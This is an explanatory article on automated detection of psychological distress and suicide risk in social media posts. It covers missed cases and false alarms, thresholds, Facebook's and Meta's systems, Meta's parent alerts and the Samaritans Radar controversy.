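# Automated detection of psychological distress in social media posts: missed cases and false alarms

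## What distress detection is and how its errors are described

Automated distress detection uses software to search what people write online for signs of a troubled mental state, so that someone can offer the writer help. A social media company, a school or a research group may run the software. Researchers work mostly with public posts from Twitter (now X) and from Reddit, a site of topic forums (subreddits) where people often write under invented names. The software can miss a person in distress or flag someone who is not.

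A *distress indicator* is a feature of a text that a reader or a program takes as a sign of psychological distress. It may be a phrase, a run of self-critical sentences or a heavy use of "I" and "me". Small differences in wording can determine whether a phrase counts as an indicator. In *Reliability Analysis of Psychological Concept Extraction and Classification in User-penned Text*, Garg, Sathvik and colleagues (2024) marked up posts from LoST, a set of Reddit posts labelled for low self-esteem. Their guidelines count "I am not funny" as an indicator but exclude "my friends think I am not funny", because the second sentence reports other people's opinion, which the writer may not share. The guidelines also separate indicators from triggers (the events that upset the writer) and from consequences, such as a wish to die.

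### Four states a system may look for

The word "distress" covers states that differ in kind and in urgency. The example posts below are invented.

*Low self-esteem.* "Everyone on my course is cleverer than me. I'm a waste of a place." Low self-esteem is a poor opinion of oneself, not a diagnosis. According to *Self-esteem*, a guide from the British charity Mind, it "isn't a mental health problem in itself", though lasting feelings of worthlessness can be a sign of one. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current catalogue of diseases, lists it among symptoms and signs, alongside perfectionism and stubbornness. Find-A-Code's *MB28.9 Low self-esteem* reproduces the entry as "low appraisal of one's self-worth". The American edition of the older ICD-10 also has a code for it, *R45.81*, in the chapter on symptoms.

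*Depression.* A post suggesting depression might read, "Third week of this. I don't enjoy anything, I can't sleep and I can't get through a page of a book." Depression is a disorder with criteria that a clinician can check. WHO's *Depression* defines it as involving low mood or a loss of pleasure or interest for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Other symptoms may include low self-worth, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts about dying. A person can therefore have low self-esteem without depression, and one gloomy post seldom shows that symptoms have lasted two weeks.

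*Suicidal thoughts.* A post expressing suicidal thoughts might read, "Lately I keep thinking about ending my life. I haven't told anyone." The clinical term is suicidal ideation, which *Suicide*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), defines as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. It ranges from a general wish to die without any plan to a detailed plan and a firm intent. A suicide attempt is a potentially injurious act carried out with intent to die. In 2024, about 14.3 million American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide and 2.2 million reported an attempt. According to *Suicidal Ideation*, a clinical overview, some people attempt suicide without prior ideation, though they may have had thoughts they did not report.

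A post that says "I've made up my mind and it will be tonight. Please look after my sister" is an explicit example of imminent danger. The *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), part of the rulebook of 988 Lifeline, the US national crisis line, defines imminent risk as a likelihood that the person will suffer serious harm or die in the very near future if nobody acts. A counsellor may reach that conclusion when someone states both a desire and an intent to die and is capable of acting on it. Counsellors can ask about all of this, but a program that reads posts has only what the person chose to write, so danger is harder to detect in less explicit posts.

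### From a post to a response

A detection system works in stages, and either error can enter at any of them. Take the invented post about ending one's life.

The system first collects text from a source the operator chooses, such as public posts, a school's email accounts or the messages in one forum. A distressed person who writes nothing there is a missed case, because the system has no text from them to analyze.

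Next, the software gives the post a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rises the more the post resembles examples of the target state. A score of 0.83 can be read as an 83% chance that the writer has suicidal thoughts only if calibration, a check of scores against how often the state is really present, supports that reading. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, found that many of the 18 studies they reviewed had done little to test calibration.

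The operator also sets a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. With a threshold of 0.8, a post scoring 0.83 gets a *flag*, meaning the system marks the post or its author for attention. The same post would not be flagged at a threshold of 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more people in distress but also flags more people who are not.

If the operator has provided for *human review*, a person then reads the flagged post, perhaps with the writer's other recent posts, and confirms or cancels the flag. Review can remove false alarms, but it can also create missed cases when a reviewer dismisses a serious post. In *Suicide risk detection using artificial intelligence*, Parsapoor, Koudys and Ruocco (2023) concluded that detection programs may flag people at risk but could not yet replace a clinician's judgement.

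The last stage is the *response*, meaning anything anyone does because of the flag. Some responses include an *alert*, a message about the flag to someone other than the post's writer, such as a parent, a friend or the police. Research papers usually report figures for the program's flags before any review, but the writer experiences only the response.

### A post or a person, a present state or a later act

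Programs that "detect suicide risk" may judge whether a single post expresses suicidal thoughts or whether a person is suicidal, based on many of their posts. *MindSET*, a 2025 benchmark built from social media data, trained models both ways, treating each post as its own document for the first and joining all of a user's posts into one document for the second. *PAT* (2026), a framework for detecting depression, uses a now common method for judging people. A first model picks out a user's relevant posts, and the system then classifies the user from that selection. According to *PAT*, when a model is trained on users alone, a single yes-or-no label for a whole account gives it little guidance about which posts mattered.

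Whether a program classifies single posts or people affects which errors it makes. A program that classifies single posts may flag someone for quoting a song, and it may miss someone whose decline shows only across two months of mildly unhappy messages. Classifying people makes it possible to use that history, but it requires following each person over time, which is more intrusive. Thirteen of the 18 studies that García-Martínez and colleagues reviewed sampled users. Some of the others used a suicidal post as the outcome, and the reviewers caution that such a label is not an independent assessment of the writer's state.

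The other difference is between detecting a current state and predicting a later event. Whether someone has suicidal thoughts today is a question of detection, and a clinician or a questionnaire could in principle check the answer today. Saying that the person will attempt suicide next month is a prediction. Parsapoor and colleagues survey theories that attribute suicidal thoughts and attempts to partly different causes. In these theories, hopelessness and negative beliefs about oneself and others contribute to the thoughts, while the move to an attempt depends more on an acquired capability to act. A program's ability to recognise suicidal thoughts therefore doesn't show that it can predict attempts. García-Martínez and colleagues similarly describe suicidal thoughts, plans, attempts and deaths as clinically related "but not interchangeable".

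Predictions are also hard to mark as right or wrong. If someone intervenes after a post is flagged and no suicide attempt follows, the flag may have been a false alarm or the help may have worked. Most research avoids this problem by labelling posts after the fact, which *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) lists as a common limitation of the field.

### Three ways to score a text

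The simplest method flags any post that contains a phrase from a keyword list, such as "end my life". Anyone can inspect the list and see why a post was flagged. But this method can flag "this exam will kill me" and miss "everyone would be better off without me". *Beyond text*, a study of suicide risk on Reddit, describes the same weakness in early research programs that learned from tweets selected by keyword. These programs depended on explicit suicidal expressions and often missed the context around them.

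To train a classifier, researchers gather thousands of posts, each with a *reference label*, the judgement used to train and test the system. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 92 studies, describes labels that come from clinicians who grade posts by hand, from users who state that they have a condition and, more recently, from another language model. The program adjusts its internal weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, so it also learns any mistakes in them. Older classifiers count words and phrases, while newer ones, such as those built on the language model BERT, account for how the words in a sentence relate to each other.

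Large language models can score posts from written instructions, without training for the task. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, had a model check Reddit posts for eight emotions associated with depression and combined the results into a severity index. They then applied the method to 469,692 comments. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, with a classifier built on word counts. Of 2,000 posts labelled "suicidal ideation", the language model working from instructions missed 650 and the classifier missed 40. Extra training on labelled posts cut the language model's misses to 181. The comparison makes the classifier look better than it is, by an unknown amount, because the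 labels came from the subreddit where a post appeared or from what its author said about themselves, and a classifier can learn how a forum's members write without learning which of them are suicidal.

### Missed cases, false alarms and the numbers that describe them

A *missed case*, or false negative, is a person in the relevant state whom the system does not flag. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a flag on someone who is not in that state. In an invented example, a system reads 100 posts by 100 different authors, 20 of whom have suicidal thoughts.

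| | Has suicidal thoughts | Does not | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 15 | 8 (false alarms) | 23 |
| No flag | 5 (missed cases) | 72 | 77 |
| All posts | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the state whom it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. *Precision*, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 23, or about 65%. The *base rate* is how common the state is among the people or posts that the system scans, here 20%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the system, so a figure from one group may not hold in another. According to NIMH, 5.5% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, including 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25.

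In practice, the same method can score very differently on these measures. One study in the review by García-Martínez and colleagues tried to identify current suicidal thoughts among 142 mostly young Instagram users in Hawaii, 33 of whom had them. The method's precision was 65%, the same as in the table, and its specificity was 92%. But its sensitivity was only 52%, so it missed about half of the users with suicidal thoughts.

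Research papers often report accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right. The system in the table scores 87%, but a program that never flagged anyone would score 80% while missing every distressed person. Another common figure is the F1 score, an average of precision and sensitivity that is pulled towards the lower of the two. Gulino and Petrucci's language model reached an F1 of 0.75 across its eight emotions, compared with 0.80 for a model trained for the task. Readers cannot work out from either accuracy or F1 how the errors split between missed cases and false alarms.

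All of these measures depend on the reference label, so if the label is wrong, a person in real distress may appear in the table as a false alarm.

### What can follow a flag

Responses run from the barely noticeable to the frightening. In rough order of intrusiveness:

1. *Helpline banner.* The author sees a crisis line's number on the screen, and nobody else learns of the flag.
2. *Private message.* A moderator or an automatic account writes to the author, who can ignore it.
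3. *Alert to a friend or parent.* Someone in the author's life now knows, whether or not the author wanted that.
4. *School call.* The school receives an alert, and a member of staff speaks to the pupil or phones the family.
5. *Welfare check.* Police or emergency services visit to see whether the person is safe.

The order reflects how many people learn of the flag and how much say the post's author keeps, and it will not fit everyone. For a teenager whose distress comes from home, alerting a parent may be worse than alerting a school counsellor.

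Crisis lines treat contacting emergency services as a last resort. 988 Lifeline (2024) expects its counsellors to contact the police or other emergency services only when harm is imminent or under way and they cannot agree on a less invasive plan with the person. It also recommends that a supervisor and the staff involved review every such dispatch afterwards. These counsellors are already talking to the person, who in most cases contacted them, whereas a system that flags posts starts without that conversation.

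People disagree about whether anyone should scan posts for distress and how intrusive the response to a flag should be. Supporters of wide flagging want software to flag anyone who might be in danger, even if this causes many false alarms, because a missed case can end in a death. Opponents of flagging without consent hold that nobody should scan a person's posts for signs of distress, or act on the results, without that person's consent. Advocates of limited flagging would allow it for the more serious states, with human review before any intrusive response and firm limits on who receives an alert.

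## The case for wide flagging that accepts false alarms

Supporters of wide flagging argue that people write things online that they do not tell clinicians, and that friends who see those posts often report them late or never. They also argue that a death is irreversible, whereas someone who gets an unneeded offer of help can ignore it. They conclude that an operator should set the threshold low and accept the false alarms.

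OpenAI has applied this reasoning to ChatGPT. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's, and the company contacts them if its software and a small team of reviewers find signs of acute distress. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company concedes that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, but thinks it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

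### What people write online but do not tell a doctor

*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* reports that up to 77% of people who die by suicide had contact with a primary care provider in their last 12 months. Those visits offer a chance to help, but some patients deny having suicidal thoughts, and one study found that primary care providers agreed poorly when rating suicide risk. A considerable number of people who die by suicide have had no mental health assessment or treatment, according to *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior*. Demand for clinicians also often exceeds supply, especially in remote areas, as *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media* points out. Screening in clinics will not find people who never reach a clinician, so supporters of wide flagging want to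 look for signs of distress in social media posts.

*A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* draws on an earlier study of emergency-room assessments, in which adolescents had expressed suicidal thoughts in social network posts, blogs, instant messages, texts and emails as well as aloud. The number of these electronic messages rose over the four years that study covered.

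This support is weaker than it first appears, because the adolescents had already come to an emergency room, so somebody knew about them, and a text to a friend is not a post that a company's software would normally scan. The study shows that distressed teenagers write about their distress, but not that public posts reveal the people doctors miss.

According to *Suicide Communication on Social Media and Its Psychological Mechanisms*, a study of Chinese microblog users, it is not clear whether people at risk tend to express or conceal their true feelings on social media. Researchers can test this by giving a sample of users a clinical questionnaire and comparing their answers with their posts. If most people at risk post nothing recognisable as distress, lowering the threshold for flagging will add false alarms but find few of these people.

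### Friends who report late or not at all

Facebook once depended on users to report worrying posts. Its engineers wrote that the company added software because users never reported many posts expressing suicidal thoughts and reported others too slowly (Facebook, 2018).

In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, the legal scholar James Toomey argues that friends are an unreliable safeguard. They may not notice, they may notice but prefer not to get involved, or the person may have driven away those who care most. Toomey once worked for the Cornell police, where welfare checks took up much of the night's work, and many such checks find a student who forgot to phone home. The existing arrangement therefore produces both missed cases and false alarms, and Toomey concludes that software need not be much better to be an improvement.

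In practice, software adds to friends' reports rather than replacing them, so that conclusion does not follow. Each new source of flags also brings its own false alarms. The useful comparison is between friends alone and friends plus software, counting both the extra people found and the extra unneeded visits. Toomey admits having no idea how effective Facebook's program was.

In *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, Mosseri (2020), the head of Meta-owned Instagram, reports that software detected more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services in the United States between August and October 2020. This suggests that software does much of the detection. However, software that scans posts as they appear will often act before a friend has seen them, so friends might have reported some of these accounts an hour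 later. The figure also leaves out everyone whom both friends and software missed.

Facebook had made a stronger claim three years earlier. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) quotes the company as saying that its AI was more accurate than users' reports. A company could check both claims by counting in its own records how often a friend later reported a post that the software had already flagged, and how often reviewers upheld the software's flags and users' reports.

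### Why supporters treat the two errors as unequal

The moral argument compares the worst result of a missed case, a death, with the usual result of a false alarm, which may be only a helpline number on a screen. Prothro, in *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence*, writes that for many families who have lost a relative to suicide, the chance to protect a life far outweighs a temporary intrusion on privacy. Prothro proposes, however, that software contact the user first and share information only with the user's permission. Someone can agree that a death is far worse than an intrusion and still object to telling a parent or the police.

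Toomey accepts much more intrusion, arguing that searching for people in immediate danger is an emergency service that rightly involves the police, and that calling the police about someone who might come to harm is a civic duty. For the same reason, Toomey rejects a scheme that scans only people who sign up. Those who stay out are probably more likely to be suicidal than those who join, so the scheme would miss the people it is meant to find. This is a guess about behaviour, and Toomey concedes that the evidence could go either way.

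Comparing a death with an unneeded banner is too simple, because a missed case seldom ends in death. In the United States in 2024, about six or seven adults reported serious thoughts of suicide for every one who reported an attempt, and most attempts are not fatal. The expected harm from missing a case depends on how likely the person is to come to harm and how likely a response would have been to prevent it. That harm can still be very great, since even a small chance of death is serious, but its size depends on evidence about whether responses work.

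Second, the cost of a false alarm depends on the response. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people and 900 of them are in no danger. If the response is a helpline banner, 900 people see a message they can close. If it is a welfare check, 900 people find the police at the door, and nobody can take that visit back. The argument from unequal harm is therefore strong for banners and weaker for each more intrusive response. An operator could reasonably use a low threshold for the banner and a much higher one for calling the police. (How low to go also depends on the base rate.)

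Research can settle most of the assumptions behind wide flagging: whether people at risk say so online, how often friends report in time, whether a response prevents harm and how often an unneeded response causes it. How many unneeded alerts to accept for each death prevented is a value judgement, and people with the same data could still disagree about it.

### Facebook's system of 2017 and 2018

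Facebook gave the fullest public account of a system built on this reasoning. The company added a notice in September 2021 that the information may be outdated, but the account still shows how such a system can work.

Facebook's first approach was a list of phrases. Dan Reidenberg, who ran the suicide prevention charity SAVE, had helped the company identify expressions that people use when they have suicidal thoughts. Single words such as "suicide" turned up too many false positives (The Ringer, 2017). Longer phrases did better but still flagged harmless posts. The engineers' example was "Ugh, I have so much homework I just wanna kill myself". A keyword rule cannot tell this joke from a serious post that contains the same phrase, because the difference lies in the rest of the sentence. The rule must either flag both posts or miss both. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*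 (Card, 2018), the program caught too many harmless posts to be a useful filter for reviewers until the team found a way around the problem.

The team turned to a classifier, which needs examples of posts that express suicidal thoughts and posts that do not. Facebook had relatively few posts that did and an enormous number that did not, but most of the latter, such as posts about lunch, were of little use for training a program on the hard cases. In Card's account, the breakthrough was a smaller set of negative examples, made up of posts that users had reported as possibly suicidal but trained reviewers had judged not to show a person at risk. Many of these were homework jokes, so the classifier had to learn what separates a joke from a serious post that uses the same words.

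The reference labels therefore record what trained staff reviewers concluded from the posts, which may differ from what a clinician would have found by talking to the people who wrote them.

The first classifier split each text into short runs of words and gave each run a weight, positive if it appeared mostly in the suicidal examples and negative if it appeared mostly in the others. The words around an alarming phrase could therefore cancel its weight. With invented weights of +2.0 for "kill myself", −1.6 for "homework" and −0.7 for "ugh", a post containing all three scores −0.3. A post that combines "kill myself" with "nobody would notice", at +1.1, scores 3.1.

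Facebook trained one classifier on the text of posts and another on the comments below them. Comments such as "Are you OK?" and "Can I help you?" suggest that people who know the author are taking the post seriously. The engineers also recorded the hour, the day of the week and whether the post was on the author's own timeline or a friend's. According to Card, experts say the early hours and Sundays can be common times for thinking about suicide.

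A random forest then combined the two text scores with this other information. This program builds many decision trees and averages their answers. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the comment score exceeds 0.6 and whether the post went up after midnight. The average is a single score for how closely a post resembles earlier posts that reviewers had confirmed.

The team later added three classifiers based on DeepText, Facebook's neural-network software for text, which represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. Two of them scored the post and the comments again. The third learned from individual comments on posts that reviewers had escalated because someone might need help in person. Those comments tended to be urgent, such as "Tell me where you are", while less pressing posts drew replies like "Call anytime". The system used the highest comment score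 as well as the average and several percentiles, so one alarmed reply among thirty cheerful ones could still affect the result. In the best version, text accounted for 80% of the weight, and the rest came from circumstances such as the number of reactions.

Posts with a high enough final score went to Facebook's Community Operations team, which handles reports. A reviewer who judged the author to be at risk could have Facebook show that person helpline numbers and prompts to contact a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook might contact the local authorities. The software also changed the order in which reviewers read reports. Rosen (2017) wrote in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the reports the software marked as most urgent reached the authorities twice as fast as others.

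Facebook ran a mix of classifiers to maximise recall (also called sensitivity), as a supporter of wide flagging would. But its engineers also wanted to keep false positives away from reviewers so that staff could reach people quickly. The argument from unequal harm tends to leave out this limit. If a reviewer has to read 300 harmless posts before the serious one, the false alarms have delayed help for the person in danger. Precision therefore matters even to someone who gives no weight to the annoyance of the people flagged.

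Facebook built the system partly for people whose friends do not report them, yet trained it on posts that friends had reported. The engineers called those posts and their comments the strongest signal they had. Someone who writes at three in the morning and gets no replies gives the system much less evidence. It probably works worst for isolated people, even though the case for not relying on friends' reports is strongest for them.

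Rosen reported that the software led to more than 100 wellness checks (Facebook's term for welfare checks) in one month of 2017, and Card reported more than 1,000 by September 2018. These counts do not show how many visits found someone in danger or how many people the system missed. *Ethics and artificial intelligence*, a 2018 journal article by Pawson, Muriello and colleagues at Facebook, discusses the ethics of these choices and the competing values behind the tools.

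### What Meta says it runs now

According to *Suicide prevention*, a page in Meta's online Safety Center, the company's current system uses machine learning to identify possible distress on Facebook and Instagram, including in live video, from signals such as phrases and concerned comments. Software still sets the order of review, and a staff member still reviews each report before Meta contacts emergency services. The page gives no error rates and does not describe the models.

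The technology operates "in many countries", but Facebook left out the European Union when it expanded the system in 2017. In 2020 Mosseri announced that software in the EU could hide or remove posts that broke the rules but could not send them to reviewers, because of discussions with regulators about privacy. The United Kingdom got the full version in April 2022, while talks with the EU's lead regulator continued. So a post in an EU country could disappear from recommendations without anyone at the company considering whether its author needed help.

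Meta's content rules also reflect the case for wide flagging, at least for mild responses. Under its *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* policy, Meta offers support resources even for vague statements that might be suicidal, including memes about low mood. It contacts emergency services only when staff fear immediate harm. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in the previous year. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1,000 checks of 2018, which covered only cases that the software had found.

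### Alerts to parents in 2026

In February 2026 Meta extended the same reasoning to families when Instagram began alerting parents whose teenager repeatedly tries to search for suicide or self-harm within a short time. Searches that count toward an alert include the words "suicide" and "self-harm", phrases that promote either, and phrases suggesting that the teenager wants to harm themselves. Instagram already blocked these searches and showed the teenager helplines instead. Parents now also get an email, text or WhatsApp message and an in-app notification, with expert advice on how to raise the subject.

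The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. They became available worldwide on 13 August (Meta, *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*, 2026). On 29 October Meta extended them to searches on Facebook (Bell, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, 2026; Broderick, *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches*, 2026).

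Only parents who use Meta's supervision tools receive the alerts. Both parent and teenager must agree to supervision, according to APH Networks' *Instagram Will Alert Parents if Teens Repeatedly Search for Self-Harm*. Toomey's worry about opt-in schemes applies here because a teenager who hides distress from a parent may also refuse supervision.

Meta set its threshold for alerting parents at "a few searches within a short period of time", without giving the number or the period. It said it was erring on the side of caution and accepts that it "may sometimes notify parents when there may not be real cause for concern". It also wants to avoid unnecessary alerts, because too many would make them less useful. For example, a parent who has had several alerts about searches for a school essay may not take the next one seriously.

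These alerts depend on searches, and evidence about posts does not transfer to them. Searches may be more candid than posts because they have no audience, but they are much shorter and give no context. A teenager who searches for "self-harm" four times may be at risk, worried about a friend or doing homework, and there are no comments from friends to help tell which. Meta's announcement of the search alerts mentions no human review of individual cases.

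The July 2026 extension of Meta's parental alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, includes human review. Software flags chats in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and a staff member reads every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, the parent still gets the alert. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* that parents do not see the exact message. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about chats, for adults as well as teenagers. Human review can remove clear mistakes, but because Meta alerts parents when in doubt, many uncertain cases still lead to alerts.

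### The dispute over the parent alerts

The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, criticised the search alerts as soon as Meta announced them. Molly Russell's family founded it after she died by suicide in 2017, aged 14. She had viewed self-harm and suicide content on Instagram and other platforms. The BBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content* quoted the charity's chief executive, Andy Burrows, as warning that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good" and that the alerts would leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared" for the conversations that follow. Molly's father, Ian Russell, asked people to imagine getting such a message at work, and doubted that advice attached to the alert would help a panicked parent.

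This objection applies even when the alert is correct. A teenager who has suicidal thoughts also loses the choice of whom to tell and when, and may face a frightened parent before either of them is ready. The argument from unequal harm covers damage from missed cases and false alarms, but a correct flag can also do damage if the response is bad. Where responses are bad, lowering the threshold exposes more people to harm, including some of those the system is most meant to help.

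Meta says in its announcement that the alerts come with expert resources and that its advisers agree the threshold is the right starting point. The resources partly address the complaint about unprepared parents, but not the one about forced disclosure. Meta can point out that both parent and teenager agreed to supervision and that it notified them both before the alerts began, but agreeing to supervision in general is different from wanting a parent to hear about a particular search.

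Critics also argued that Meta should keep harmful material away from teenagers. RTTNews reported that the company said it already hides such content from them and blocks searches for it, and that it disputed the claim that Instagram recommends it to vulnerable teenagers. Josh Golin of Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, accused Meta of shifting the burden to parents. According to Ortutay (2026), in *As Meta battles addiction claims in court*, Golin also linked the timing of the alerts to two trials over harm to children that Meta was then fighting. The trials may explain why Meta acted in February, but they don't affect whether an alert helps a family.

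Several people who work on child safety took Meta's side. Its announcement quotes Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, who called the alerts "a meaningful step forward", and Vicki Shotbolt, chief executive of Parent Zone, who said that parents need this information to support their teenagers. Larry Magid, who runs ConnectSafely, had urged Meta to adopt the chat alerts and thought they struck the right balance between privacy and a parent's need to know. Meta chose whom to quote in its announcement, so these endorsements are weak evidence of what experts in general think. Separately, the British online-safety charity SWGfL, in *Instagram Releases Alerts for Parents When Teens Search for Self-Harm/ Suicide Terms*, welcomed measures that make parents more aware of risks.

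Neither side has offered evidence about what happens in a family after an alert. Meta could collect some by asking parents and teenagers a few weeks after an alert whether it was warranted, whether they talked, and whether the teenager then got help or stopped confiding in anyone. It would also need to follow similar families who received no alert, because a teenager who repeatedly searches for these terms may get better or worse regardless of what a parent does.

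## The case against flagging people who have not agreed to it

The families in the dispute over Meta's alerts had agreed to supervision, but most people whose posts are scanned have agreed only to a website's terms of service, and many don't know about the scanning. Opponents of flagging people without their consent think it is wrong even when the software makes no mistakes.

In a hypothetical case, a woman with 150 followers on a public account writes at three in the morning, "Another week of pretending I'm fine." A program correctly infers that she has suicidal thoughts and emails three of her followers: a friend, a colleague and a former partner who used to threaten her. This is not a false alarm, but the colleague now knows something the woman had kept from people at work, and the former partner knows that she is especially vulnerable.

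### Harm from a correct flag

The flag contains information that the woman did not post. She wrote about pretending to be fine, and the program added that she was suicidal. In *Samaritans Radar* (2014), the data protection specialist Jon Baines made this point about a Twitter app run by the British charity Samaritans, arguing that it handled more than a public tweet because it attached its own judgement that the author might be calling for help. *Samaritans RADAR monitors tweets* (2014), from the European digital rights group EDRi, adds that such judgements could count as new personal data of uncertain accuracy.

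This argument is weaker when the post is explicit. Someone who writes "I keep thinking about ending my life" has already disclosed the thought, and a flag mostly draws more attention to it. But a program that infers depression from posting hours or growing use of "I" and "me" reveals something the writer has not said and may not have recognised. The objection is therefore strongest against the subtle detection that supporters of wide flagging hope will find people whom keyword lists miss.

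An alert can also reach the wrong person, and accuracy makes this worse. A reliable system shows an abuser when the target is most vulnerable, while one that flags jokes about homework reveals little. A former Samaritans volunteer quoted by Baines asked, "What if your stalker was a follower?" One reader of Baines's post doubted that a stalker would bother with an app, since stalkers tend to read everything anyway. That may be true of obsessive stalkers, but a school bully or a resentful colleague might not read so closely without an alert.

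People who know that software monitors their posts may also stop writing. Practical Ethics' *Twitter, Apps, and Depression*, a post on an Oxford University blog, argues that some depressed people hint at their feelings online because they cannot talk to those close to them. If they expect the hints to trigger an alert to the same family and friends, they may give up posting. They would lose an outlet, and attentive friends would lose the signs they used to notice. Self-censorship would add missed cases, because a program cannot flag a post that nobody writes. A test on old posts, written before people knew about the software, would not reveal these cases.

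Writing about distress can also help in itself. According to *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, Responsible Data's case study of the Samaritans app, the app's designers assumed that a negative tweet was a cry for help, but many people with mental health problems were just expressing how they felt, often among others who understood. An alert prompts others to intervene when the writer may not have asked for help. Practical Ethics adds that if such apps became common, a depressed person might dismiss a friend's real concern as the work of an algorithm, even if the friend had never used such an app.

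The Practical Ethics post describes its two worries as speculation, and a reader replied that people use the same reasoning to avoid asking a friend about suicide. The comparison is imperfect because a person asked by a friend knows who is asking and can decline to answer, while the woman in the example does not know that anyone has received an email. Still, researchers would need to compare what people post before and after learning of a detection system to find out how much self-censorship it causes.

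### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a charity best known for its telephone helpline, launched Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. The digital agency Jam built the free web app, which was aimed mainly at people aged 18 to 35 (Samaritans, 2014). Responsible Data reports that the charity had identified cases in which people tweeted about suicide, received no reply and later died by suicide. Samaritans wanted to give friends a second chance to see such tweets.

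After a Twitter user subscribed on the charity's website, the app scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed. It looked for phrases such as "hate myself", "tired of being alone" and "nobody cares about me". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether it was worrying. Subscribers who said yes received guidance on offering support. The tweet's author received no notice that a follower had subscribed, that the app was scanning their tweets or that it had sent an email about one of them.

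Samaritans cited a 2013 study as scientific support for the app. The study linked the rate of tweets from users judged to be at risk with suicide rates. This suggests that Twitter might help to track suicide risk across a population, but it does not show that a single tweet can identify a person in danger, as the app needed to do.

Digiday (2014), a trade publication for marketers, reported that 3,000 people had signed up within days and that the app was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts. Each person who agreed to use the app therefore exposed, on average, more than 500 other accounts to scanning.

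Organisations that often used the trigger phrases could ask Samaritans to exclude their tweets, and after complaints the charity extended this option to individuals. Adrian Short, a technology writer, rejected the arrangement in the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), which gained 1,253 supporters. Short argued that people who had never heard of the app could not opt out, and that those who had would still have to let Samaritans record who they were. Short demanded that the charity include only people who had explicitly opted in. Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, said that users could make their tweets private. Baines replied that the people who would lock their accounts for this reason might be among the most vulnerable.

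In the app's first published FAQ, Samaritans also said that the app would store flagged tweets for 30 days, along with a count of flags against each person a subscriber followed. Samaritans soon cut the period to seven days and removed the mention of the count, which Ferns described as left over from an earlier stage of development. The count would have been more sensitive than any single email because it would have built up a history of someone's apparent distress.

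Samaritans defended Radar for several days, then suspended it on 7 November, nine days after the launch. In the suspension statement, Ferns (2014) apologised to anyone the app had inadvertently distressed and said the charity would test changes to it. In a fuller apology on 14 November, the charity said it had learned that it "must consult even more widely". It closed Radar permanently on 10 March 2015 and deleted the data. In a later account on its website, Samaritans lists the absence of consent, the risk of self-censorship and possible use by bullies among the concerns that led to the suspension. The charity then spent six months consulting the public and privacy experts on how it should offer support online.

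The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated Radar. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), a post on Baines's blog, reproduces the ICO's letter to the charity of 19 December 2014. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act", which is more cautious than the blog's headline that it had failed to comply. The ICO also observed that most of the app's testers had some connection with the project, and that many were keen for it to succeed.

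The letter mentions no complaint indicating that the app caused anyone damage or distress during its short life. Short's petition says that many people on Twitter were already censoring themselves or planned to, and that some felt discouraged from phoning the Samaritans helpline. These reports came from people angry enough to comment, and nobody appears to have measured how many followed through. Radar is therefore good evidence that secret scanning can destroy trust within days among the people it is meant to help, but much weaker evidence that it does individuals lasting harm.

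### Where the 4% figure came from

Accounts of Radar often repeat that only 4% of its flags were genuine. The ICO's letter attributes the number to "figures in the media" and applies it to email alerts, while Digiday credits The Register, a British technology news site, and applies it to tweets. A reader's comment under Baines's post cites a media report that 10 of the 258 accounts flagged on the first day, or 3.9%, belonged to people who were actually suicidal. This is probably where the 4% figure came from, but the link is unconfirmed.

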